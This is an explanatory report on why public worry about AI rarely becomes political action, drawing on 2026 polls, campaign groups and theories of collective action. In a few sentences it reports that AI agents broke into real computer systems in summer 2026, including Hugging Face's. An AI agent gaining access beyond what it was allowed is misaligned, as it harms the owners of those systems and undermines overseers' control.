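# Turning public concern about AI into active public support, across demographics and political views

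## What separates being worried about AI from acting on it?

Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is now an ordinary opinion in the United States. In June 2026, 52% of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, a figure that appears in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

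Far fewer people take political action on AI than worry about it. Hundreds joined the campaign group Pause AI UK's protest in London in November 2026 to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Campaigners want to know how worried people come to write, vote or march, and whether the same methods work across ages, incomes and political views.

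### What people mean when they say AI worries them

People mention jobs most often. In the same Pew survey, 71% of adults expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Parents and teachers have other concerns. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reported a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI would make education worse. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* notes that critics also object to chatbots that talk romantically with children. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre (a warehouse of the computers that AI runs on) in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Other concerns include privacy and the use of artists' work without permission.

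Misuse and loss of control are two more worries that sound alike but lead to different remedies. Misuse means that people do harm with AI, for instance by breaking into computer systems or faking a voice to commit fraud. Loss of control means that an AI system itself acts against human wishes and nobody can stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. "AI risk" covers the whole range of harms, from unemployment to the end of civilisation. "Existential risk" means only the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control.

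Two people who both say they are concerned about AI may be worried about very different things. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18% named false information, 17% worried about people's ability to control AI, and 11% named crime and other malicious uses.

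People are also more likely to see AI as bad for society than as bad for themselves. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally. A campaign for an international treaty or against a local substation would overcount its supporters if it included everyone in the worried majority.

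### Passive concern, active support and the issue public

Passive concern means agreeing that AI is a problem, or backing regulation in a poll, without doing anything about it. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, for example, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his chief worry was job losses, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Passive concern can still be strong, and Theusch has more at stake than many people who march.

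Active support means taking political action on AI that requires giving up time, money or another goal. Examples include choosing a candidate based on their position on AI, contacting a representative, donating, attending events and organising.

Worry about AI and action on it are separated by salience, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Two voters may both want stricter rules for AI companies, but one ranks the subject below petrol prices, health care and schools and soon forgets it, while the other will not vote for anybody who opposes those rules. A pollster who asks only for their position records the same answer for both. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that the effect of a policy opinion on someone's choice of candidate should depend on how important that opinion is to the voter.

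People who find an issue that important form its issue public, the minority who care enough to follow it and act on it. The idea goes back to a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse, who thought that most citizens have no settled opinion on most policies but that many have one on a subject close to their lives. *Government policy and citizen passion* suggests that such people think about the issue often, see the competing candidates as far apart on it, and choose between presidential candidates partly because of it. It is less clear how many such people there are. In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) tested a new way of finding them and concluded that issue publics exist but are smaller, and focused on more specific questions, than scholars had presumed.

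That finding should lower hopes of turning a worried majority into an active one, but it also suggests that a small group may be enough to matter. John Zaller later reassessed his book on how public opinion forms. He concluded that he had overstated the importance of the positions people give in surveys and understated the importance of opinions that political elites cannot easily shape. He thought issue publics were among the things the book had left out.

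### From answering a poll to running a group

Political acts can be ranked roughly from least to most demanding: answering a poll, signing a petition, contacting a representative, choosing a candidate based on the issue, donating, attending events, and organising. An invented person, Ruth, illustrates the differences. She is 46, keeps the books for a building firm in a small Ohio town, and has a son who does his homework with a chatbot.

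A pollster calls Ruth one evening, and she says that AI concerns her more than it excites her. She is thinking partly of her son and partly of her job. The call takes ten minutes. Her answer makes up a fraction of a percentage point of the poll's result, and nobody in office hears about her individually.

A week later a friend sends Ruth a petition. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on 20 October 2026, had one button to sign the demand "Freeze AI Now" and another to join the walkout. Campaigners call each of these an ask, a specific act that a campaign requests of a person. Ruth signs but does not join. Signing takes her less time than the poll did, but she has now put her name to a particular remedy, and the campaign can contact her again. Signing takes so little effort that it is on the border between passive concern and active support.

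Next Ruth writes to her member of Congress, which has become very easy. On the *Reach Your Officials About AI* page of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, a visitor enters an address and ticks the topics that matter most to her. The centre then drafts a message, which she can edit, and sends it for her. Ruth's representative now has a message from a constituent with a name and a postcode, but he also knows how little effort such messages take. ControlAI, a campaign group, says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 of them, though the number of people must be smaller because one person can send several. If Ruth had telephoned, or met a member of his staff for twenty minutes, he would have learned more about how much she cares.

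Ruth has voted for the same party all her life, but in this year's election its candidate opposes new rules on AI and his rival supports them. Changing her vote takes no money or extra time, but it means giving up what she wants on taxes and abortion, and nothing she has done so far has required that kind of sacrifice. She will switch only if AI matters more to her than those issues, meaning its salience is high. For a loyal partisan, this may be harder than donating or spending an afternoon at a march, so the order of the scale is only approximate. The ballot is also secret, so unless Ruth tells someone why she switched, the losing candidate has to guess.

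Suppose Ruth also gives $40 to a campaign. The money pays for someone else to work on the issue while she is at her desk. But donating is also the way of acting that gives an ordinary citizen the least influence. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each put $25 million into a political network that wants light regulation. Matching either man's contribution would take 625,000 people giving as much as Ruth.

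Attending an event takes an evening or a Saturday, and a person's neighbours can see them do it. People asked to do this begin to care exactly what the demand is. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) explained that he went because the organisers had one precise demand that he admired, and that he would have stayed away from a march about the diffuse idea of "AI BAD". At a London march in February 2026, described in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the leaders of PauseAI spoke about existential risk, while other speakers, including a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple, talked about different harms. A head count at such an event shows how many people cared enough to come, but gives little indication of which worry brought them.

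If Ruth goes on to organise, she starts getting other people to act. PauseAI US's volunteer advertisement, *Local Group Leader*, lists the work as recruiting, lobbying elected officials, gathering signatures, and building relationships with local activists and the press. Scholars and campaigners distinguish organising from mobilising, which gets existing supporters to do one thing, such as sending a message before a vote. Organising trains people to recruit and lead others, and it takes many evenings before anyone can tell whether it has worked.

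People do not always take these steps in order. Emma, a 28-year-old London bartender, had never taken direct action before she joined Pull The Plug, a group of about 300 people who disrupt industry events. Her alarm had grown over the summer of 2026, when AI agents from the company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning that the technology could kill everyone. Soon she was filming two companions as they unfurled a banner at a technology dinner in a hotel. Her story comes from a Guardian report, available as a repost in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. She told the reporter that she wanted to show others they did not have to feel powerless, which is nearly the opposite of what Theusch said.

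### Why campaigners care about the difference

A politician can read that most voters think AI is moving too fast without learning whether any of them will vote against her, fund her opponent or come to her next public meeting. If none of them will, she can safely ignore them, while the companies on the other side have lobbyists and money and will notice what she does. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause was already popular with the American public and that his group's job was to turn that popularity into action. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, said of the public that "it's not a question of convincing them as much as telling them" that they have a voice.

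This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but politicians sometimes act on a public opinion before it has hurt them politically, because they expect it to later. Not everyone who fears AI wants a mass movement, either. The researcher Anton Leicht has argued that such a movement would probably fall for crude slogans and confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Some evidence suggests that people who join groups differ from those who only share the concern. Claassen (2013) compared members of ten American interest groups with non-members and found that the members held distinctive and more extreme policy views, mostly because of their party and ideology. A politician who hears only from active supporters of AI regulation may therefore misjudge what the worried majority wants her to do.

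### Who is campaigning

Several organisations appear repeatedly in the evidence, and they disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Two are networks of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates.

- PauseAI is a federation of local citizens' groups that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist, in the words of PauseAI Global, its coordinating body. PauseAI US is a separate organisation.
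- ControlAI briefs lawmakers and helps constituents write to them, in pursuit of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. It does not support moratoriums on data centres, because in its view they do nothing about extinction.
- Stop The AI Race marches on company offices in San Francisco with one demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other laboratory does the same.
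- Local data-centre groups are residents who oppose a particular building. Computer Weekly's *AI enters its ‘grassroots backlash’ era* lists their complaints: noise, water, power prices, blackouts, and tax breaks for sites that offer few permanent jobs.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC network that backs candidates who favour a lighter regulatory touch, as The Texas Tribune (2026) put it. Besides Andreessen and Horowitz, its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
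- Public First is the rival network, which WYSU (2026) describes as positioned in direct opposition to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave its non-profit arm $40 million, according to Gage, and it supports candidates of both parties who want binding rules for AI companies.

Apart from the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, every poll cited above sampled adults in the United States, as did most of the research on issue publics. Some of the acts hardly exist in the same form in other countries. British law caps what outside groups may spend on an election, and British voters who dislike a planned data centre usually have to object through the planning system, whereas many Americans could vote on the question directly in November 2026.

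## How worried is the public, and how much does AI weigh in its votes?

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans worried about AI ranged from 39% to 80%. Much of that spread comes from how pollsters worded their questions.

Three surveys cover the first half of the year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. NBC News questioned 1,000 registered voters, by telephone and online, between 27 February and 3 March, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on an online panel surveyed twice: 1,330 adults in February and March, and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, Annenberg could see whether individuals had changed their minds.

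| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | How concerned are you about AI? | 80% very or somewhat concerned; 18% not so concerned or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm; 34% more good |
| NBC News, in The Washington Times, February–March | Do AI's benefits outweigh its costs? | 57% no; 34% yes |
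| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | What will AI's impact on the US be over the next 10 years? | 42% negative; 32% equal; 17% positive |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | The same question | 39% negative; 35% equal; 18% positive |

Quinnipiac's 80% is so high partly because it combines the 42% of adults who were "somewhat concerned" with the 38% who were "very concerned." Quinnipiac asked about excitement separately, and 35% of adults said they were very or somewhat excited. The two shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both concerned and excited. Pew's June figure of 52% is lower because Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement.

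About a third of the panel chose the middle answer to Annenberg's question, but they are not necessarily indifferent. When Annenberg asked about particular areas of life, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61% expected harm to children's safety online, and 57% expected AI to help medical research. Someone who holds all three views could reasonably say that the good and the bad will balance out.

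Opinion on regulation is more one-sided. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In Annenberg's panel, 65% said in the spring that the government had done too little, and 68% said so in the summer. Only 8% said "too much" either time. People are less sure what they want the government to do. A third of the panel could not say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Someone who answers "too little" might want labels on faked videos or a halt to the technology.

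Worry about AI grew quickly between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. In a February poll by Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, 62% of voters thought that AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and 9% thought the reverse. Yet only 30% of Quinnipiac's employed respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Most American workers expect AI to eliminate jobs but aren't worried about their own, which may be one reason AI has so little influence on how they vote.

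### Few voters rank AI among their top issues

Unlike those questions, a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, asked voters to choose between AI and other issues they care about. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

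Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues. They make up roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, 5% or 6% ranked AI in their top two. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue.

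The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since people can care about an issue without giving it much weight in their vote. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks people see worrying possibilities in AI, but that the danger stays theoretical until they see an effect on their own lives. He cited some evidence from the same poll, in which voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already have the most contact with AI. Some people who call extinction "likely" may also be expressing general dread, and would not stand by the forecast if something depended on it. The poll cannot separate these explanations.

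Voters may also see little use in voting on AI when the parties look alike to them. In NBC's March poll, 33% said both parties were inadequate on AI, 24% saw little difference between them, 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% preferred the Democrats. Most voters did not see the wide gap between the parties that an issue public typically sees.

Echelon Insights (2026), another polling firm, asked voters in June to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%. The cost of living was the first choice of 29% and among the top two for 46%. Together with The Argument's 6%, these results suggest that around one in twenty voters placed AI in their top two in early summer.

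### 56% or 1%? The polls of November 2026

NBC News' exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 produced far larger numbers: 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, gave a very different figure from polling done after the vote. He said in a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

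The exit poll is too large for chance to explain the gap. The research firm SSRS runs it jointly for the television networks and the Associated Press, an arrangement SSRS (2025) described after the previous year's elections. Matching figures from NBC and CBS therefore come from the same interviews and do not confirm each other. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that SSRS interviewed about 80,000 registered voters between late October and election day, with a sampling error of 0.6 percentage points. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) later put the number at more than 100,000. SSRS combines pre-election interviews with interviews at polling places and later weights them all to the actual results. Even so, Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with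 Trump*, advised readers to treat such figures as estimates, especially on election night.

Unlike the other question, the SSRS question had voters rate data centres and several other subjects one at a time, without choosing between them. About half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote, and about half said the same of the cost of living. Together with the 23% for data centres, that comes to more than 120%, so many voters must have called more than one subject crucial. The 56% also looks smaller beside the roughly nine in ten voters who called corruption a major factor and the similar share who said so of living costs (CBS News, 2026). Those larger figures evidently include people who answered "crucial", because *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for "over half" of voters.

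Cygnal's question seems to have made each voter pick one answer from a list. Buchanan's phrase "the bottom option" suggests this, though Mills reported neither the wording nor the number of people Cygnal asked. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper from Ohio, could honestly tell SSRS that living costs, corruption and the data centre outside her town were all crucial to her vote, and then tell Cygnal that the cost of living drove it. She would be counted in the exit poll's 23% but not in Cygnal's 1%.

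The exit poll also included a forced-choice question, so the two methods can be compared within one survey. When SSRS asked voters to pick the top issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and roughly 3 in 10 the state of democracy, Boston 25 News reported. Immigration and health care each drew only about 1 in 10. AI can therefore have drawn only a small share, if SSRS offered it as an answer at all. The type of question probably explains most of the gap between 56% and 1%, and the gap doesn't imply that either pollster made an error.

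The subjects also differed. Buchanan was talking about AI, while the exit poll asked about AI data centres, which people oppose for many reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Damage to the environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The two subjects do overlap, since CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good mostly opposed a data centre in their community. But the 23% does not measure how many voters considered AI itself crucial.

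### What a rating and a forced choice can prove

An importance rating measures how many voters give an issue some weight once an interviewer has raised it. That is useful to a candidate deciding whether to welcome a data centre, because it indicates how many people might hold the decision against her. But it does not show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Someone who had always meant to vote Democratic could call them crucial as another complaint about the party in power.

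In The Conversation's survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The influence could go in either direction. Some voters may have chosen a candidate because of data centres, and others may have adopted the view from a candidate they already liked.

A forced-choice question measures how many people put a subject above everything else on the list, which is about as close as a single poll question comes to counting an issue public. But it doesn't distinguish people who rank the subject a close second from people who don't care about it at all. An issue that a voter ranks third can still decide their vote if they think the candidates are equally good on the economy.

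The answers also depend on what the pollster lists. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) reports four waves of polling in which voters named their first and second priorities for Congress. In three of the waves, between 27% and 36% chose government corruption. In the other it was not an option, so voters who would have chosen it had to name something else. Voters can also express many of their fears about AI by choosing another issue. A voter who thinks a chatbot will take her job can answer "jobs and the economy", and one who blames a data centre for her electricity bill can answer "cost of living".

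Cygnal's own results show that a low ranking reveals little about what people want. When the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after their victory, voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. In August, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026), based on 1,500 likely voters, had listed data centres among the forces shaping the election.

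Campaigners who need people to choose a candidate because of AI should still plan on only about 1% of voters putting AI first among issues, and perhaps 5% putting it in their top two. These figures matter much less when AI or data centres are the only thing on the ballot, because people can vote on a local data-centre measure without giving up their preferred tax policy. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 such measures that Mills counted in November.

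All of these figures come from prompted questions, in which the pollster names the issue. Fewer people would probably mention AI in response to an unprompted question, which would ask them to name the country's most important problem without offering a list.

### Did the break-ins of summer 2026 make AI matter more?

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would raise AI's salience. Jain thought something similar had happened with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls showed that voters opposed overturning it but gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. If Jain is right, a survey from a quiet month is a poor guide to how people will vote after a disaster.

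Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, including Hugging Face's. This offers a partial test of how such news affects public opinion. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to ask comparable people the same question before July and again after September.

Annenberg's panel has the right design, but its second round ended on 19 July, before most of the incidents were public, so it is more useful as a baseline. Between the spring and the summer, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, and the share who expected AI's impact to be negative fell by 2.4. Neither change was statistically significant. Among the people who answered both times, the average shift towards "too little" was 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1, so there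 may have been no shift.

That calm period makes a later jump easier to spot, but on Quinnipiac's questions, worry had already risen by 11 points or more in the year before any of the break-ins. So if a poll in October 2026 found more alarm than one in the spring of 2025, the pollster could not attribute all of the increase to the break-ins.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of AI's salience comes from two different firms. Echelon found in June that 1% of respondents named AI as the country's biggest issue, and Cygnal found in November that 1% named it as what drove their vote. The questions differ, because the first called for a judgement about the news and the second was about a choice between candidates. The shares are also so small that a poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect a doubling. But the comparison makes a large shift unlikely, such as one that would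 have put AI anywhere near the cost of living.

AI can also keep the same rank while concern about it rises, if people become more worried about everything at once. Voters in November were unhappy about petrol and food prices, corruption and a war with Iran. Some may have cared more about AI than they had in June but still cared more about three or four other issues. The break-ins were also not much like the end of *Roe*, which changed what many women could legally do. Most voters had no dealings with the companies whose systems the agents entered.

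Opinion did shift sharply on one question, with opposition to new data centres in people's own area rising from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two rounds. Most of that rise came too early for the break-ins to explain it. Among people who answered both times, the average rise was 12.5 points (confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), while their views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Annenberg did not ask why people had changed their minds about data centres, but a general increase in alarm about AI is an unlikely explanation, because its other questions showed no such increase.

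## Why do most people who agree never take part?

Opinion on data centres shifted quickly in the first half of 2026, but opinion can shift without many people acting on it. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania forced more than 150,000 residents to leave their homes temporarily. Local people then founded an organisation to stop the plant restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with those aims took part in its activities, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people come to join social movements. The researchers, Walsh and Warland, also collected reasons from the 87% who stayed out, and only 4% of them said the problem was not serious.

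So most people can stay inactive even when they take a danger seriously and live near it. Social scientists have tried to explain this since the 1960s, and their theories make different predictions about AI.

### Leaving it to somebody else

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote about collective goods, which everybody gets once anybody has them. A law against pollution cleans the air both for the people who lobbied for it and for those who never heard of it. According to Klandermans's summary in *Collective Action* (2015), Olson thought a rational person would therefore "free ride", letting others do the work and enjoying the result, unless some reward or penalty depended on whether she took part. These rewards and penalties, called selective incentives, can be as small as a T-shirt, a free train ticket or the disapproval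 of friends.

Most of what AI campaigners want is a collective good. If Congress makes AI companies test their models before release, the rule protects Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, whether or not she wrote to her representative. A treaty that prevented human extinction would be about as pure a collective good as possible. On Olson's account, Ruth could badly want such a treaty and still do nothing to help bring it about.

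A company, by contrast, can benefit from lobbying even if no other company joins in. Suppose a rule would cost it $1 billion, and its lobbying lowers the chance of the rule by one percentage point. That lobbying is worth $10 million to the company. By Olson's logic, a few firms with a great deal at stake will therefore organise long before millions of people who each have a little at stake.

The reasons people gave at Three Mile Island only partly fit free-rider theory. *Micromobilization* counts all inactive sympathisers as free riders, but just 5% of them said that others could do the job. The most common reason, given by 26%, was that they did not know the organisation existed, and another 8% said that nobody had invited them. Family and personal matters were cited by 18%, while 9% were against joining any group and 5% felt politically powerless. Some people may have cited family because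 they were reluctant to admit leaving the work to their neighbours, but those who had never heard of the organisation could not have decided to free-ride on it.

Klandermans adds that Olson's theory explains why people stay at home much better than it explains why anyone turns up. Selective incentives don't solve the problem, because somebody has to provide them, and everyone would rather somebody else did. Yet some people take on the work knowing that others will benefit without helping. They care a lot and think nobody else will do it. If AI groups get their volunteers this way, the volunteers will hold stronger views than the worried public, as Claassen found among members of American interest groups.

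### When the stake is your own life

Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, took up a related puzzle. Earlier theorists had concluded that voting usually costs people more than they can expect to get back, yet people vote. The two political scientists wrote the decision as a formula, which works for other political acts too:

R = PB − C + D

R is what a person gains overall by acting, and she acts if it is above zero. B is the benefit to her if her side wins, and P is the probability that her act decides the outcome. C is the time, money and trouble that acting takes. D is whatever she gets from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty.

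Suppose Ruth believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing her, and that a successful campaign would cut this to 5%. She values her life at $10 million, so success is worth $500,000 to her. The campaign asks her to join a Saturday march, which would cost her $100 in fares and lost time. Suppose her presence has a one in 100 million chance of deciding whether the campaign succeeds. PB is then half a cent, so unless D makes up the difference, she loses almost the whole $100 by going. To break even without D, she would need a one in 5,000 chance of deciding the outcome.

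The table changes the stakes. All of the figures are invented.

| What Ruth has at stake | B | P | PB | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of her own death, which the campaign would halve | $500,000 | 1 in 100 million | Half a cent | $100 |
| Her own certain death, which the campaign would certainly prevent | $10 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | $100 |
| A 10% chance of everyone's death, halved, if each of 8 billion lives matters to her a thousandth as much as her own | $4 trillion | 1 in 100 million | $40,000 | $100 |
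| A data centre near her house, on a local ballot when she is already at the polling station | $3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $3 | $1 |

B can be large enough to justify marching only if it includes other people's lives. Ruth's own life isn't nearly enough, but if she gives even a little weight to everyone else's, the march looks well worth her Saturday.

I don't expect that result to move many people, and there are decent reasons to distrust it. Ruth can't tell a chance of one in 100 million from one in 100 billion, and at the lower figure PB falls to $40 and she should stay at home. She also can't be sure that marching helps. If a clumsy movement would set back good policy, as Anton Leicht fears, then a huge B makes her presence more harmful. By the same arithmetic, she should also give up bookkeeping to campaign full time, and anyone who could describe a big enough catastrophe would have a claim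 on her time.

Voters don't seem to reason this way in any case, since those in The Argument's poll who expected extinction rarely made AI a top issue. For most people, then, C and D determine whether they take part. Campaigners can reduce C, for instance by drafting Ruth's letter for her. D is harder to influence. It includes the feeling that one ought to take part and what *Why people protest* (2010) describes as expressive motivation. For example, people may march against a war to show their anger, even if they know the march will not stop it.

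D also creates a problem for the theory. In a 2006 retrospective note with the same title as the original article, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook discussed whether D had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. If a researcher infers a strong sense of duty from the fact that somebody voted, the formula can explain anything. To test it, the researcher has to measure duty separately, such as by asking people about it before the election.

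Ordeshook also explained that he and Riker had originally wanted to show that people respond to how close an election is, which affects P, and that duty was not the point. He admitted that their data on closeness were weak. For AI, P may be a more useful part of the theory than duty. In the table, the data centre matters far less to Ruth than her life does, but she has a much better chance of affecting the outcome and voting takes almost no effort, so she votes even if D is zero. The formula predicts that people will act against a local data centre before they act against extinction, even if extinction frightens them more.

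### Waiting for others to go first

Ruth's calculation so far leaves out what her neighbours are doing. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. In the paper, each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Joining a riot, for example, becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

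Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

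The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter warned that nobody can safely infer what individuals want from what a group does. He thought the model would be especially useful where most people favour an action but nobody takes it.

If r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. Participation stops growing when everyone willing to act alongside that many others is already acting. The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. Participation stops at about one person if the standard deviation is 10, but reaches nearly all 100 if it is 15, because the wider spread includes more people who will act with few or no others.

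A small AI protest is therefore weak evidence that few people would ever march. Ruth might join a walkout if five of her colleagues did, and they might be waiting for her. The model also suggests that visible acts help a campaign more than private ones. If Ruth messages Congress from her kitchen, nobody sees her do it, so it doesn't count toward anyone else's threshold. But campaigners who haven't measured anyone's threshold can use the model to excuse any failure, because they can always say that one more person might have drawn in the rest.

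People also have to decide whether to attend a march before they know who else will come, so they rely on their expectations. Klandermans points out that these expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a poor turnout stay at home and so cause one. This seems to conflict with his remark about activists who step in because they think nobody else will, but the two observations probably apply to different acts. A march needs many people, whereas one person can start a local group by booking a room and sending the emails.

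### From 74% to 4%

In 1983 the Dutch peace movement held a mass demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and Oegema's 1987 study of it gave researchers a standard way to describe how a large group of sympathisers shrinks to a much smaller group of participants. *Micromobilization* reports that 74% of the people they sampled opposed the missiles but only 4% attended, or about one opponent in 18.

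*The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) divides attending a protest into four steps. A person has to sympathise with the cause, hear about the event, want to go, and be able to go, in that order. People who pass the first step are the movement's mobilisation potential, meaning everyone who agrees with its aims and could in principle take part. In the Dutch case, 26% of the population did not sympathise with the cause, and the later steps removed another 70%.

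*Patterns of Mobilisation* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) reports that nobody took part in the demonstration unless the campaign had reached them. Flyers, posters and advertisements reached more people than personal contacts did, but knowing somebody who planned to go did much more to make people want to go. People also had to believe that the demonstration would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if it didn't stop the missiles. Illness or work kept some motivated people at home.

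Because the percentages multiply, a campaign that concentrates on persuasion can add little to turnout when most people already agree. If every Dutch adult had opposed the missiles, and the same proportions had passed the later steps, attendance would have risen from 4% of the population to 5.4%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because late converts tend to be less committed. Doubling the share who passed any one of the later steps, where that was possible, would have doubled the crowd. Most Americans already think the government does too little to regulate AI, so campaigners there may be in a similar position.

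A turnout of 4% for one event is also rather good. Klandermans cites surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which 6% or 7% of people had joined any lawful demonstration in the previous 12 months. About a quarter had signed a petition. It is unrealistic to expect most people who worry about AI to march, since no movement has achieved that among its sympathizers.

People are more likely to follow through when the act is easier. Oegema and Klandermans later studied a petition against the same missiles. Among people who had said they intended to sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest still failed to sign. Assuming that nobody who changed their mind signed, about 70% of those who had intended to sign did so. Most of the people who dropped out had been weakly committed from the start. Those who changed their minds also tended to lack support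 from the people around them, and those who still intended to sign but never did had little contact with anyone who had signed.

The Dutch ratio doesn't apply directly to American polls about AI, because the Dutch opposed a particular weapon and a decision about it was pending. An American who tells a pollster that she worries about AI has not endorsed any demand, so she may not have passed the first step.

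A march can also fill without a large organisation behind it. On 15 February 2003, people in many countries demonstrated against the coming war in Iraq. Walgrave and Klandermans found that about half of the participants they surveyed in eight countries had no ties to the groups that staged the protests. In the United States and Britain, 62% had none. Opposition to the war was already widespread, and people learned about the marches from newspapers and television. An AI disaster might bring out people with no ties to the organisers in the same way. But the survey covered only people who turned up, so it can't show how many others heard the same news and stayed at home.

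### Who has the time, and who gets asked

The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady argued that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked them.

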